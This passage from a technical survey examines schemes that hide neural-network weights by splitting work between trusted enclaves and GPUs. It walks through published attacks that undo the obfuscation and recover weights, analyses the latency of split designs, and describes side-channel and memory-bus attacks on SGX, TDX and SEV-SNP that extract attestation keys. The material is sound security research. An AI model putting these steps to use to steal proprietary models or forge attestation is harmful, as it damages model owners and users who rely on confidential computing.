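For example, fine-tuning might change a public column from (3, 4, 1) to (3.0, 4.2, 1.1). The defender halves the new column and adds a mask of 20 in the third position, which gives (1.5, 2.1, 20.55). The angle between this and the public column is about 72°, so ArrowMatch would probably miss the connection. But if the masks for all columns share this direction, the attacker can ignore the third position in every column. The remaining pairs, (3, 4) and (1.5, 2.1), differ in direction by just over 1°.

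In a real layer, v can point in any direction, so the attacker has to find it first. The attack has four steps:

1. **Estimate the direction of v.** The attacker subtracts the average column from every disguised column, then uses singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The strongest direction is almost exactly that of v.
2. **Remove it.** The attacker deletes the part of each public and disguised column that lies along this direction.
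3. **Match the columns.** The attacker compares what is left by angle and chooses the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
4. **Rebuild the weights.** For each matched pair, least squares gives the scaling number pᵢ and the amount of mask. The attacker subtracts the mask and divides by pᵢ.

The final step starts from the disguised column rather than the public one, so the result keeps nearly everything the model learned from private data. It loses only the part along v, where the attacker cannot separate the private change from the mask and effectively uses the public model's value.

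The first step works because v is a weighted sum of hundreds of columns, which makes the mask large compared with the variation in the weights. In three models, the estimated direction was always within 0.032° of the true one. If v and the column sizes behave as they did in these models, the estimate should improve as layers get wider, so large language models may be easier targets than BERT-Base.

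The researchers attacked six models that they had protected with ArrowCloak's published code. The table shows the four with a measure of task performance.

| Model and task | Columns matched | Protected model | Rebuilt model | Outputs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 images | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, sentiment (SST-2) | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
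| GPT-2, sentiment (SST-2) | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps | 99.92% | 89.61% (overlap) | 87.58% (overlap) | 98.35% |

The other two were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The attack matched practically all of their columns, but there is weaker evidence that the rebuilt generators behave like the originals. Given the same prompts and random seeds as the original, one rebuilt model drew emoji with the right main subject but different accessories and backgrounds.

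The complete attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds. The attack depends on having the right base model. With a GPT-2 trained separately from the protected model's base, it matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt model was right 51.8% of the time on a task with two possible answers. An attacker can easily notice that the base is wrong. The average gap between a column's best and second-best cosine similarity was 0.80 with the correct base and 0.01 with the wrong one.

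### Does a higher mask rank help?

A designer could use r secret directions instead of one, which makes the mask harder to separate from the weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* tests this on BERT-Base with the sentiment task. The attacker did not know r but estimated it correctly every time, because the strength of the directions drops sharply after the mask's last direction. The last column compares the amount of arithmetic needed for the correction with the amount needed to do all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

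| Mask rank | Columns matched | Outputs that agree | Correction work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

At rank 512, the rebuilt model agrees with the original no more often than chance. But the correction then takes as much arithmetic as running the multiplications in the TEE, so the designer gains nothing by using the GPU. At rank 64, the TEE already does an eighth of the work, but the attack still succeeds.

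The figures for high ranks probably overstate the protection. A mask with 512 directions hides two-thirds of each 768-dimensional column, but the attacker still gets the private values for the other third and has the public values for the rest. ArrowRevelio stops after combining these values. An attacker who then trained the resulting model on a few hundred of the protected model's answers, as in the earlier attacks, would probably recover much more of the protected model's accuracy.

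### One formula for every combination

Instead of a larger mask, a designer might combine several kinds of disguise in a clever order. Zhou and colleagues show that the order makes no difference. Any affordable combination of permutation, scaling, sparse masks and low-rank masks has the form

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them.

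The proof uses a few rules to rearrange any sequence of these steps. Shuffling columns and then scaling them is the same as scaling them by reordered numbers and then shuffling. Adding a low-rank mask after scaling is the same as adding a different mask of the same rank before scaling. Two low-rank masks add up to one whose rank is at most the sum of theirs, and two shuffles make one shuffle. Applying these rules repeatedly reduces the sequence to one sparse mask, one low-rank mask, one scaling and one shuffle.

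LoRO uses only L, while ArrowCloak uses L, D and Π. An attack that can undo the complete formula should therefore work against both, and against any future design built from the same parts. Zhou and colleagues call the formula the "security boundary" of these designs, meaning the most general disguise the parts can make. Their attack on it, called Collapse, exploits key refresh.

### Why refreshing the key helps the attacker

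Each refresh gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same weights, and comparing the copies reveals what changed.

LoRO is the simplest case. Suppose the GPU holds W + L₁, then W + L₂, then W + L₃. Subtracting the second copy from the first cancels the model weights and leaves L₁ − L₂, whose columns use only the secret directions of the first two masks. The difference between the first and third copies uses only the directions of L₁ and L₃. The only directions common to both differences are normally those of L₁, and the attacker can find those of L₂ in the same way. The attacker can then split L₁ − L₂ into its two parts and subtract L₁ from the first copy. This recovers the exact weights, apart from rounding errors, without a public base model.

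A refresh that also changes the order and scale of the columns prevents this simple subtraction. Collapse deals with such refreshes in three stages, using at least four copies.

To put the copies in the same order, the attacker takes a set of columns from each of two copies and calculates the rank of the combined set, which is the number of independent directions it contains. Suppose each set has 32 columns and each mask has rank 2. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the combined rank is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36. If they have only 31 originals in common, the rank is 37. The attacker starts with random sets and swaps columns one at a time, keeping the swaps that lower the rank, until the rank reaches 36.

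The attacker then leaves out one column from each set. If the remaining 31 still match, the two omitted columns come from the same original. Once all 32 are paired, the attacker adds pairs of new columns and repeats the test until the whole layer is in order. Scaling the columns does not prevent this, because it changes a column's length but not its direction.

Once the columns are aligned, the attacker finds the directions of the low-rank masks by looking for what different groups of columns have in common, much as Saini, Jiang and Liu found the hidden integrity tests. A mask hides only the part of a column that lies in the mask's few directions. ArrowRevelio uses a single copy, so it has to fill in that part from the public model, whereas Collapse can get it from another copy whose mask uses different directions. Solving one set of linear equations per column recovers both the mask and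 the relative scale.

**Finishing the surrogate.** The attacker replaces weights that the sparse mask has probably changed and otherwise proceeds as in ArrowMatch.

A larger mask rank might not help much. Zhou and colleagues' conditions for removing the masks require 6r independent directions, where r is the mask rank. Their example uses rank 2, but in a layer of width 768 the equations could in principle handle masks of rank up to 128, since 6 × 128 = 768.

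They conclude that refreshing keys more often can make a model easier to steal. Never refreshing them isn't safe either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one copy. A single copy of LoRO may be even easier to attack. It has no shuffle to undo, so subtracting the public weights leaves the low-rank mask plus the small changes from fine-tuning.

In the experiments, the sparse mask stayed the same while everything else changed. Zhou and colleagues argue that refreshing it too would not stop the attack, because most small selections of rows would contain no masked weights. An attacker could repeat the rank test on many random selections and take the lowest stable result. The attacker could then use the selections with unusually high ranks to identify which weights the sparse mask had changed. Zhou and colleagues describe this version but report no measurements for it.

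### What Collapse recovered

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse against the stronger disguises on the same ten combinations of model and task on which it had already defeated NNSplitter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard. The table gives the average surrogate accuracy for Collapse and for the simple attack, which leaves the disguise in place.

| What the attacker has | Simple attack | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
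| Weights disguised with LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| Weights disguised with ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| Weights disguised with all four transformations | 39.69% | 89.97% |
| Unprotected weights | – | 91.11% (weights copied directly) |
| Black-box access | – | 62.51% (no private weights) |

In all 30 cases, the surrogate was at most three percentage points less accurate than one built from unprotected weights. Combining all four transformations lowered its average accuracy by less than one point compared with LoRO alone.

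The intermediate results show that the attack removed the disguise rather than training a new model. Over three runs on BERT-Base with all four transformations, it aligned 100% of the columns, recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity and then restored the correct order of every column. It also found more than 99% of the weights changed by the sparse mask.

Against the same kind of mask, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.66× for the simple attack and 1.45× for Collapse, which are very different from LoRO's own 0.94×. Unprotected weights gave 1.46×. The studies are not directly comparable in every detail, but as with the earlier disguises, a figure below 1.00× shows only that one attack failed, and the weights may still contain useful information.

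The tests cover only the way each system disguises its weight matrices. A full version of LoRO or ArrowCloak might, for example, limit how many refreshed copies an attacker can collect. Like the earlier tests, these used single runs, classification tasks and fairly small models. These limitations matter less for ArrowCloak, because two separate research groups broke it with different methods.

### Mixing rows as well as columns

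The same study proposes a stronger disguise, which it calls O_ext. The GPU receives

M_X⁻¹(W + L + S)M_W

where M_W mixes columns and M_X⁻¹ mixes rows. The TEE multiplies the input by M_X first, which cancels the row mixing, and undoes the column mixing in the GPU's result.

To keep this cheap, each mixing matrix combines only two columns or rows at a time. With two secret numbers α and β, it replaces columns w₁ and w₂ with

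w₁ + βw₂ and αw₁ + (1 + αβ)w₂

The inverse is just as simple, so the TEE needs only a few operations per number. Secret shuffles before and after the mixing hide which columns belong together. In the designers' prototype, a block took about as long to run as with ArrowCloak.

Column mixing alone would probably not be enough. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and equally long, their sum has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. Most other columns would have a cosine close to zero with the sum, so an attacker could look for the two best matches instead of one and then calculate the proportions. Mixing and shuffling the rows makes this much harder, because it rearranges the numbers inside every column and the attacker has to work out the row and column changes together.

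Most of the security seems to come from the secret mixing, and the low-rank mask may add little. The mask has the same low rank after mixing, so an attacker may be able to find and remove it as ArrowRevelio does.

Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse on O_ext for nine of the ten combinations. The surrogates averaged 62.23% accuracy, compared with 89.67% against the best earlier disguise in each case. Their average relative attack accuracy was 1.00×, but individual results ranged from 0.78× to 1.31×. A black-box attack would do better wherever the result is below 1.00×, and if the attacker switches to one in those cases, the average rises to about 1.06×.

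The more serious limitation is that Zhou and colleagues did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise. The attack looks for individual columns that survive in each copy, which O_ext is designed to remove. TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak also did well against attacks that were not tailored to them. Zhou and colleagues do not claim general security and leave attacks on the mixing matrices to future work.

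### Masks with a cryptographic basis

In MOSAIC, the preprint that criticised ArrowCloak's security argument, Chiang and colleagues also propose a system. According to *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), this system hides both the inputs and the model from the GPUs that do the multiplication. Its security argument rests on LWE and a related problem, Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), in which most of the errors are zero but a few can be any number.

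Merbaum and colleagues use LPN in a system that protects only inputs, and their method shows how such a mask can be cheap to remove. Slalom needs a separate large multiplication to prepare every mask. Here, the client starts with a large public matrix G and makes each mask in three steps:

1. It chooses a secret list e that is almost entirely zeros, and calculates the mask eG.
2. It adds the mask to the input and sends the result to the GPU.
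3. It subtracts the mask's effect, eGW, from the GPU's answer. Because GW is the same for every request, the client can prepare it once and then combine only the few rows that e selects.

This resembles the static basis of ten stored vectors, but with a suitable G the masks do not stay in a small space that an attacker can map. If LPN is as hard as cryptographers believe, an observer cannot tell the masks from completely random numbers.

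The method is hard to apply to a model with secret weights. G must have at least as many rows as the layer is wide, or the masks would again fall in a smaller space. The table GW is therefore at least as large as W, and the TEE would have to keep it secret, because anyone who knows both G and GW can usually calculate W.

MOSAIC hides the weights too, but it adds random noise to the calculation, so the outputs are not exact and there is a small chance of an error. It also does not check whether the GPUs calculated correctly. Merbaum and colleagues, whose own system competes with MOSAIC, criticise both points but do not dispute that MOSAIC keeps the model secret. A proof based on LWE or LPN is stronger evidence than a failed attack, as long as the reduction runs in the right direction and the system uses the parameters that the proof requires.

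MOSAIC's trusted hardware has to do far more work than a phone's enclave could manage. Merbaum and colleagues describe a data centre in which a trusted GPU, such as a confidential one, passes work to untrusted GPUs over a fast connection. In their comparison on Qwen2.5-72B, MOSAIC used three untrusted H200s, and the trusted side alone spent 43 milliseconds on each token. MOSAIC could therefore help an operator who has a few confidential GPUs and many ordinary ones, but not a company that wants to protect a model on a customer's phone.

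## Where does the time go when an enclave and a GPU share the work?

Splitting a model between a TEE and a GPU moves nearly all the arithmetic to the faster GPU, but the published speedups are often modest. When ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times faster than full shielding, the GPU was computing for only 16% of the time. The rest was spent moving data between the TEE and the GPU and on the TEE's own work. Which of these takes longer depends on the software and on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating an answer.

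### Four sources of delay

The time T for one pass through a split model has four parts:

T = C·t₀ + D/β + T_TEE + T_GPU

The total time is C·t₀ + D/β + T_TEE + T_GPU. C is the number of round trips between the TEE and the GPU, and t₀ is the fixed delay of each trip, however little data it carries. D is the number of bytes moved, and β is the bandwidth. T_TEE is the time for the masking, the corrections and the non-linear steps, and T_GPU is the time for the multiplications on the GPU. The four terms are added because each step needs the result of the one before, so one side waits while the other works.

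Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, has 28 blocks. If the TEE computes the attention products itself, each block needs four crossings: one for the three matrices at the start of the attention module, one for the matrix at its end, and one for each of the two feed-forward steps. At an assumed 0.1 milliseconds per crossing, the fixed delay is

28 × 4 × 0.1 ms = 11.2 ms

This delay occurs once for the whole prompt, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass, but it recurs for every token of the answer, because the model needs each token before it can compute the next. The fixed delays alone therefore add 5.6 seconds to a 500-token answer and limit the model to 89 tokens per second, even with an infinitely fast GPU.

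Unlike the fixed delay, transfer time grows with the number of tokens processed at once. If the feed-forward module is four times as wide as the model, each token sends 16 numbers per block across the boundary for every unit of the model's width. At a width of 1,536 and 4 bytes per number, that is 2.75 MB per token over 28 blocks. At an assumed bandwidth of 10 GB per second, the transfer takes 0.28 milliseconds, compared with 11.2 milliseconds of fixed delay. For a 512-token prompt, the transfer takes 141 milliseconds and the fixed delay remains 11.2. More bandwidth therefore helps mainly with long prompts, while reducing the number of crossings or the delay per crossing helps mainly with answers.

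Batching requests spreads the fixed delay over more tokens, but a phone usually has only one user.

### One block of BERT-Base, phase by phase

Zhou and colleagues timed one block of BERT-Base under ArrowCloak and reported the attention and feed-forward modules separately, in milliseconds. The totals and shares are calculated from their figures.

| Phase | Attention | Feed-forward | Whole block | Share |
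|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 24.2 | 42.4 | 66.5 | 7.2% |
| GPU computation | 5.5 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 0.7% |
| Transfer | 251.0 | 138.6 | 389.6 | 42.2% |
| Recovery in the TEE | 313.9 | 146.6 | 460.6 | 49.9% |
| Total | 594.6 | 328.2 | 922.8 | 100% |

An infinitely fast GPU would save only 6 of the 923 milliseconds.

Much of this is due to how the prototype was built. Its trusted side is a Python program running in Occlum, a library operating system for SGX. It exchanges data with the GPU program through sockets, which are designed for communication between separate programs or machines. If the test used 768 tokens, as the accompanying single-layer tests did, the feed-forward module moved about 24 MB in 139 milliseconds, or roughly 170 MB per second. That is about one-sixtieth of the 10 GB per second assumed above.

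An optimised system could let the enclave write into ordinary memory that the GPU reads directly. At 10 GB per second, the whole block's transfers would take about 7 milliseconds instead of 390. But the block would still take 540 milliseconds because the recovery phase would not change.

Recovery could probably be faster too. For a single 768 × 768 layer, Zhou and colleagues measured 3.05 milliseconds to remove a rank-1 mask, 0.87 to undo column scaling and 4.12 to undo a shuffle, or about 8 milliseconds for the three steps that ArrowCloak needs. A block produces nine times as many outputs, which suggests roughly 75 milliseconds, but the recovery figure in the breakdown is 461. That figure may include the TEE's non-linear steps, which have no separate entry. Compiled code that made all three corrections in one pass over the data should be considerably faster than Python code that makes them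 one after another.

These measurements are also too noisy to rank similar disguises. Zhou and colleagues report 903 milliseconds for their own disguise, O_ext, and conclude that it takes about as long as ArrowCloak. But O_ext spent 73 milliseconds more on obfuscation and 78 fewer on transfers, although both disguises should move about the same amount of data. Without the transfers, O_ext takes 11% longer. The extra time is still a small drawback if the disguise resists attack, but it could become a larger share of the total in a system with fast transfers.

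### The same disguise in faster software

In the ArrowCloak study, Wang and colleagues ran whole models on the same type of desktop (with a GTX 1080) and the same software framework as in the TEESlice tests. The times below are in milliseconds per input.

| Design | ViT-Base | BERT-Base or GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shielding | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
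| ShadowNet | 305 | 670 | 6,042 |
| TSQP | 230 | 493 | 4,382 |
| Slalom | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

With ArrowCloak, all 12 blocks of BERT-Base took 725 milliseconds. The Python prototype took 923 milliseconds for a single block, so it would need about 11 seconds for all 12, or 15 times as long. Differences in hardware and text length may account for part of this gap, but both use the same disguise. The prototype's time is therefore a poor guide to how fast a finished product could run.

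The well-known speedup of 2.83x is an average over three models, ranging from 2.40x for ViT-Base to 3.64x for GPT2-XL. Larger models gain more because the GPU's advantage grows with the size of the matrices.

Slalom splits the model but leaves the weights visible, so its running time reflects the split alone, without weight obfuscation. It is only 3.4 to 5.4 times faster than full shielding. ArrowCloak takes 42% to 50% longer than Slalom, while TSQP takes about 1% longer because its correction is a single scaling step. Most of the delay would therefore remain even if obfuscation took no time.

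Wang and colleagues' breakdown of ArrowCloak's time is less extreme than the one from the Python prototype. Recovery took 40.7% of the time, the non-linear steps 23.2%, transfers 19.8% and GPU computation 16.3%. They suggest overlapping the transfers for one input with the TEE's work on another. The system could then handle more requests per second, but a single user would wait just as long, because the steps within one request depend on each other.

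None of these times includes a key refresh, which requires the TEE to disguise every weight again and send out the new versions. For a model with 1.54 billion 16-bit weights, that means sending about 3 GB, which takes 0.3 seconds at 10 GB per second, plus the time to prepare the new matrices inside the TEE. The delay would be noticeable in a system that refreshes its keys every few requests.

### Why counting operations gives the wrong answer

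The share of arithmetic left inside the TEE, which designers often use to describe a split, can be a poor guide to running time. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown of ArrowCloak, recovery took two and a half times as long as the GPU's work. Yet the correction takes only 0.2% as much arithmetic as the multiplications it protects. Even if the TEE is 30 times slower than the GPU, the correction should take about 6% as long as the GPU's work.

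The estimate is wrong because it ignores the time needed to access the data. In a 768 × 768 layer, the GPU performs 768 multiplications for each number it returns. The TEE may perform only two or three operations on that number, but it still has to receive the number, read it from memory and write the corrected value back. Encrypting enclave memory makes this slower.

In the single-layer tests, undoing a shuffle took nearly five times as long as undoing column scaling, even though unshuffling involves no arithmetic and undoing the scaling needs a division for every number. Scaling processes the numbers in memory order, while a shuffle fetches them from scattered places. Operation counts don't predict the GPU's time well either. In the Python prototype, the attention module kept the GPU busy nine times as long as the feed-forward module, with half as many weight multiplications.

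Better guides to where the time goes in a split model are how often data crosses between the TEE and the GPU, how many values cross, and how many times the TEE has to read each value. Communication delay is also why Wang and colleagues' AegisGuard keeps only some of the adapters in the TEE.

### Letting data pass through several layers without the TEE

The most direct way to remove crossings is to choose disguises that cancel between layers. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, multiply each weight matrix by secret random matrices on both sides. For the first layer, the TEE turns the input X into PXQ₀ and the weights W₁ into Q₀⁻¹W₁Q₁. The GPU then calculates

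(PXQ₀)(Q₀⁻¹W₁Q₁) = PXW₁Q₁

The next layer's weights are stored as Q₁⁻¹W₂Q₂, so Q₁ cancels in turn. The result is still disguised by P on one side and now by a new secret matrix, Q₂, on the other, so it can go straight into the following layer. The TEE only has to disguise the input and correct the output, however many layers there are. In the 28-block example, this cuts the number of crossings from 112 to one and the fixed delay from 11.2 milliseconds to 0.1.

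Activation functions are harder because they work on individual numbers, and the disguise mixes the numbers together. Amulet first turns the mixture into a shuffle, which does not interfere with an activation function. To avoid exposing the shuffled values directly, it spreads them over a larger matrix that also contains randomly scaled copies. After applying the function, the GPU restores the original form of disguise. This adds four matrix multiplications to a simple step, so Amulet crosses between the enclave and the GPU less often but gives the GPU more work. A disguised ResNet-50 also takes up more storage, at 266 MB compared with 90 MB for the original.

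Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on 12 models, one input at a time, using a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10870H and an RTX 2070 GPU. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the GPU, and about 2.9 times as long for all four sizes of GPT-2. It was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave, but that comparison covers only image networks because the transformers did not fit in the enclave.

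These latencies exclude the time needed to prepare the fresh masks that Amulet uses for every request. Preparation took only 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smaller image networks, but 0.71 seconds for BERT-Base and 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. A device can do this work while idle, as with Slalom's masks. Under continuous use, though, the laptop could prepare masks for only about 1.4 BERT-Base requests per second, no matter how fast its GPU was.

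Amulet's security is also doubtful. For GELU, the activation function in BERT and GPT-2, the GPU receives tables that convert between the two forms of disguise. According to the published formulas, one table consists of the shuffled rows of a secret matrix Q, with rows of zeros between them. An attacker could apparently read those rows and use them to reduce one side of the next weight matrix's disguise to a shuffle. Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the GPU's data, including these tables, reveal nothing about the weights, but the proof is hard to reconcile with the formulas. Until someone resolves this conflict, Amulet is better evidence that avoiding crossings saves time than that it can be done safely.

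*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, also lets disguised activations pass through consecutive layers of a language model. It disguises them with shuffles and with reflections applied to small groups of columns. A reflection undoes itself when applied twice, and the small groups keep the TEE's work light. The paper reports a speed-up of up to 13.80 times over earlier obfuscation schemes. A gain this large is plausible if crossings took up most of the earlier schemes' time, but it would shrink if those schemes ran on software with faster crossings.

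### Which published speed-ups can be compared?

The headline figures use different baselines, so they measure different things. A dash in the table marks a detail that was not published with the headline figure.

| Design | Headline result | Baseline | Hardware | Models | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowCloak | 2.83× faster | Full shielding | SGX, GTX 1080 | ViT-Base, GPT2-Base, GPT2-XL | – |
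| LoRO | 1.49× the latency | Unprotected model | SGX and TrustZone | – | – |
| Amulet | 2.8–4.8× the latency | Unprotected model on the GPU | SGX, RTX 2070 | 12, from AlexNet to GPT2-XL | – |
| Amulet | 8–9× faster | Full shielding | SGX, RTX 2070 | Image networks | Not applicable |
| SLIM | Up to 13.80× faster | Earlier obfuscation schemes | – | Language models | – |

Reported speedups over full shielding depend heavily on the full-shielding baseline. Xiong and colleagues report that LoRO had 1.49 times the unprotected latency and full shielding had 112 times, which makes LoRO about 75 times faster. ArrowCloak was 2.83 times faster than full shielding. Both designs subtract a low-rank mask in the TEE, and ArrowCloak's additional scaling and shuffling cannot account for a 26-fold difference.

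Paging probably explains part of it, because a fully shielded model that pages constantly is a very slow baseline. LoRO avoids paging by building the masks for all layers from a few shared factors. According to Xiong and colleagues, the factors fit in tens of megabytes, while separate masks for a 7-billion-parameter model could take up several gigabytes. Sharing the factors could also help a thief, because finding them in one layer might reveal much of the other layers' masks.

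The 1.49 figure depends just as much on the speed of the unprotected model. If protection adds 100 milliseconds, a model that takes 200 milliseconds without it runs at 1.5 times its original latency, while one that takes 20 milliseconds runs at 6 times. At 1.49 times, LoRO's protection takes up only a third of the total time. For ArrowCloak on the GTX 1080, the TEE's work and the transfers took up 84%, which implies roughly six times the latency of an unprotected model. A slower device on the untrusted side would lower LoRO's relative overhead without reducing the time that protection adds.

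The safest comparisons are between designs that the same team ran on the same machine. Wang and colleagues found that ArrowCloak was at most 8% slower than ShadowNet and 41% to 47% slower than TSQP. Mao and colleagues found that Amulet was 1.5 to 3 times faster than TSQP and TEESlice. Both teams built on the TEESlice framework and tested TSQP, and using TSQP as a common baseline suggests that Amulet would run about two to four times faster than ArrowCloak. This estimate is rough because the machines differed and Mao and colleagues had to change TSQP to use floating-point arithmetic instead of the quantized numbers it was designed for.

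SLIM's 13.80 is a maximum measured against other split designs, and ArrowCloak's 2.83 is an average measured against full shielding, so ranking or multiplying them makes no sense.

The language models in the ArrowCloak and Amulet tests only classified text, which takes one pass per input. A chatbot needs a pass for each token it generates, so ArrowCloak's many crossings between the enclave and the GPU could slow it by much more than the published average.

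## What defeats a design that exposes no weights?

Full shielding and TEESlice keep every private weight off the GPU, and strong enough obfuscation would make the weights on the GPU useless to a thief. All three approaches still depend on the TEE being secure. Researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs by observing encrypted memory, by attaching cheap circuit boards to a server's memory and, on AMD processors, with software alone. A customer can also copy a model without breaking any of these protections, by querying it enough times.

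Most studies of protected models assume that the TEE is secure. Zhou and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, and also transient-execution attacks, which exploit instructions that a processor begins and then cancels. Mao and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the machine's external memory still cannot read the TEE's memory. On a server, the two kinds of memory are hard to separate, because an enclave's encrypted data sits in the same memory chips as everything else.

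### What encrypted memory reveals

Encrypted memory can leak information even if nobody can decrypt it. In current server TEEs, the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this deterministic encryption one of the fundamental problems with these TEEs. An observer who sees the encrypted bytes change from A to B and back to A knows that the original value has returned. If the program stores only a 0 or a 1 there, knowing one value is enough to read all the others.

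Weights are hard to read this way. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which holds eight 16-bit weights and has far too many possible values to list. The weights also stay the same while the model runs, so an attacker has no changes to observe.

Activations reveal more because ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into zero. Suppose a block holds four 32-bit outputs, each independently zero half the time. All four are zero in about one run out of 16, and the same encrypted bytes reappear each time, while almost any other combination appears only once. An observer who recognises those bytes as zeros learns the signs of four of the layer's results, and collecting signs over many known inputs narrows down the weights.

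HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, extracts model weights through this kind of side channel, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. A related attack, CipherSteal, recovers users' inputs. For both, the attacker must be able to observe the encrypted memory. AMD's Zen 5 server processors hide this memory from the host's software, but not from a device attached to the memory bus.

The operating system can also see which pages of memory an enclave uses, even when it cannot read them. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovers weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its results) from incomplete records of memory accesses. The code for an activation function may use different memory for different inputs, for example if it has a shortcut for large numbers. An attacker who sees the pattern change learns that a layer's result has crossed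 a known threshold, which gives an equation involving the weights.

This leak threatens split designs as much as it does full shielding, because nearly all split designs keep the activation functions inside the TEE. Programmers can remove it by making the code use memory in the same way for every input. They have done this for many cryptographic libraries, but machine-learning libraries have received much less attention.

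The evidence on power consumption is more mixed. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from power measurements is harder than people think, but it cites earlier work that found weights leaking from GPUs in edge devices. Such leaks matter most when the GPU computes on the true weights, as a confidential GPU does. They matter less with TEESlice or weight obfuscation because the attacker can already read everything on the GPU.

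### Circuit boards on the memory bus

An attacker who can open a server can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 needed equipment costing about $1,000 or less.

| Attack | Year | Memory type | Equipment | Protection attacked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
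| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | under $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Reads and changes SGX memory, falsifies SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | under $1,000 | SGX | Extracts a key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Extracts Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | under $200 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Takes control of TDX virtual machines and forges their attestation |

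WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. When a processor signs an attestation report, the signing code repeatedly reads values from a small table, and the secret key determines which value it reads each time. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, the attacker can recognise the values, as in the 0-or-1 example, and work out the key.

Battering RAM uses a board that makes two memory addresses lead to the same place after the processor has finished its startup checks, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. The attacker can then use one address to read or replace what the enclave stored under the other.

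The DDRop attack drops writes to encrypted memory, so the processor later reads an old value as if it were current. The old value still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that a newer one is missing. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this to put a protected virtual machine on Intel TDX into debug mode. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

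TEE.fail and DDRop require physical access and control of the server's software, and a machine's owner has both. TEE.fail takes three minutes according to Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of a company that uses TEEs. An attacker can install De Meulemeester and colleagues' board in minutes, and it runs at the memory's normal speed. Earlier DDR5 boards had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

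Intel made these attacks easier when it enlarged SGX enclaves. According to Chuang and colleagues, it switched to deterministic encryption, which SGX on older client processors did not use, to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The change also removed protection against replaying old data. An enclave big enough for a language model therefore has weaker memory encryption than the small enclaves that made full shielding so slow.

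Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The fifth generation includes the Xeon Gold 6530, which Chrapek and colleagues used for their language-model tests.

### What a stolen attestation key gives a thief

A thief with a stolen Intel key can sign a false attestation report for a program that runs outside any TEE. The report passes the model company's check, so the company sends the thief the key that decrypts its weights. The thief can get private slices or obfuscation keys the same way.

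An attacker can use a key taken from one computer to produce a false report on another. If a company accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, one compromised machine anywhere can be enough. Installing updates doesn't help, because Chuang and colleagues took keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. They could then run GPU workloads, including the software around a language model, with no TEE protection at all. They did this without breaking the GPU's own isolation. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but the customer must still trust the processor's side of the system to use that GPU.

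Attestation can also fail at the network connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a client can check a legitimate server's report but send its encrypted data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. A model company that sent its weights over such a connection would face the same risk.

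### Attacks that need only software

Opening a server in a guarded data centre is difficult even for an insider, but three attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP published in 2026 need no added hardware.

The first attack, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), changes how the processor's internal network routes data during startup. This misleads the security coprocessor, a small separate processor that sets up SEV-SNP's protections. A malicious host can then read and change the memory of any protected virtual machine and forge attestation reports.

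AMD has issued or scheduled firmware fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists some Zen 5 products. It describes only a risk to integrity, meaning that an attacker could change data. Schlüter and colleagues found that the attacker can also read data, which matters more to a model's owner.

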